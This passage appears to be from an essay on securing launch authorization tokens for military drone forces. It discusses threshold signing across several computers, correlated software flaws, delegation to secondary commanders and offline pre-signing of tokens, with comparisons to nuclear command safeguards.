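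Nuclear command has computer networks too, and Blair worried that intruders might use them to send false launch orders. The risks differ partly because a nuclear force may never send a real launch order, while the drone force needs thousands of signatures a day, each useful to an intruder who can slip a false request in among the genuine ones.

Requiring several computers to sign each token would make this harder. *Resilient and Privacy-Preserving Threshold Vehicular Public Key Infrastructure (VPKI)* (2023) describes a system that renews a road vehicle's token only if a set number of separate authorities approve. Suppose an army has five signing computers, any three of which can together issue a token, and an intruder has a 10 percent chance of taking over each one. If those chances are independent, the intruder has less than a 1 percent chance of taking over at least three.

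The five computers may not be independent. In the vehicle design, the authorities consult the same database, so a false entry there could mislead all of them. If the computers ran the same software, they would also have the same flaws, and an AI model that could break into one could probably break into the rest. To get most of the benefit, the army would need different software, networks and staff for each computer.

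Rebolo and colleagues suggest letting secondary commanders sign credentials too, within limits set for the mission. The force could then survive the loss of its main commander, but an intruder would have more computers to attack. Donald Cotter had described the same trade-off in deciding how many places should hold nuclear codes.

An army could avoid part of the problem by signing all twelve tokens on an offline computer before launch. The networked computer would store the later ones and release one every half hour. An intruder in that computer could ground the drones or keep them attacking in the valley for the full six hours, but could not sign permission to attack anywhere else. The commander would have to go back to the offline computer to sign such permission, which would be a serious handicap if the rocket launchers had moved to the next valley.
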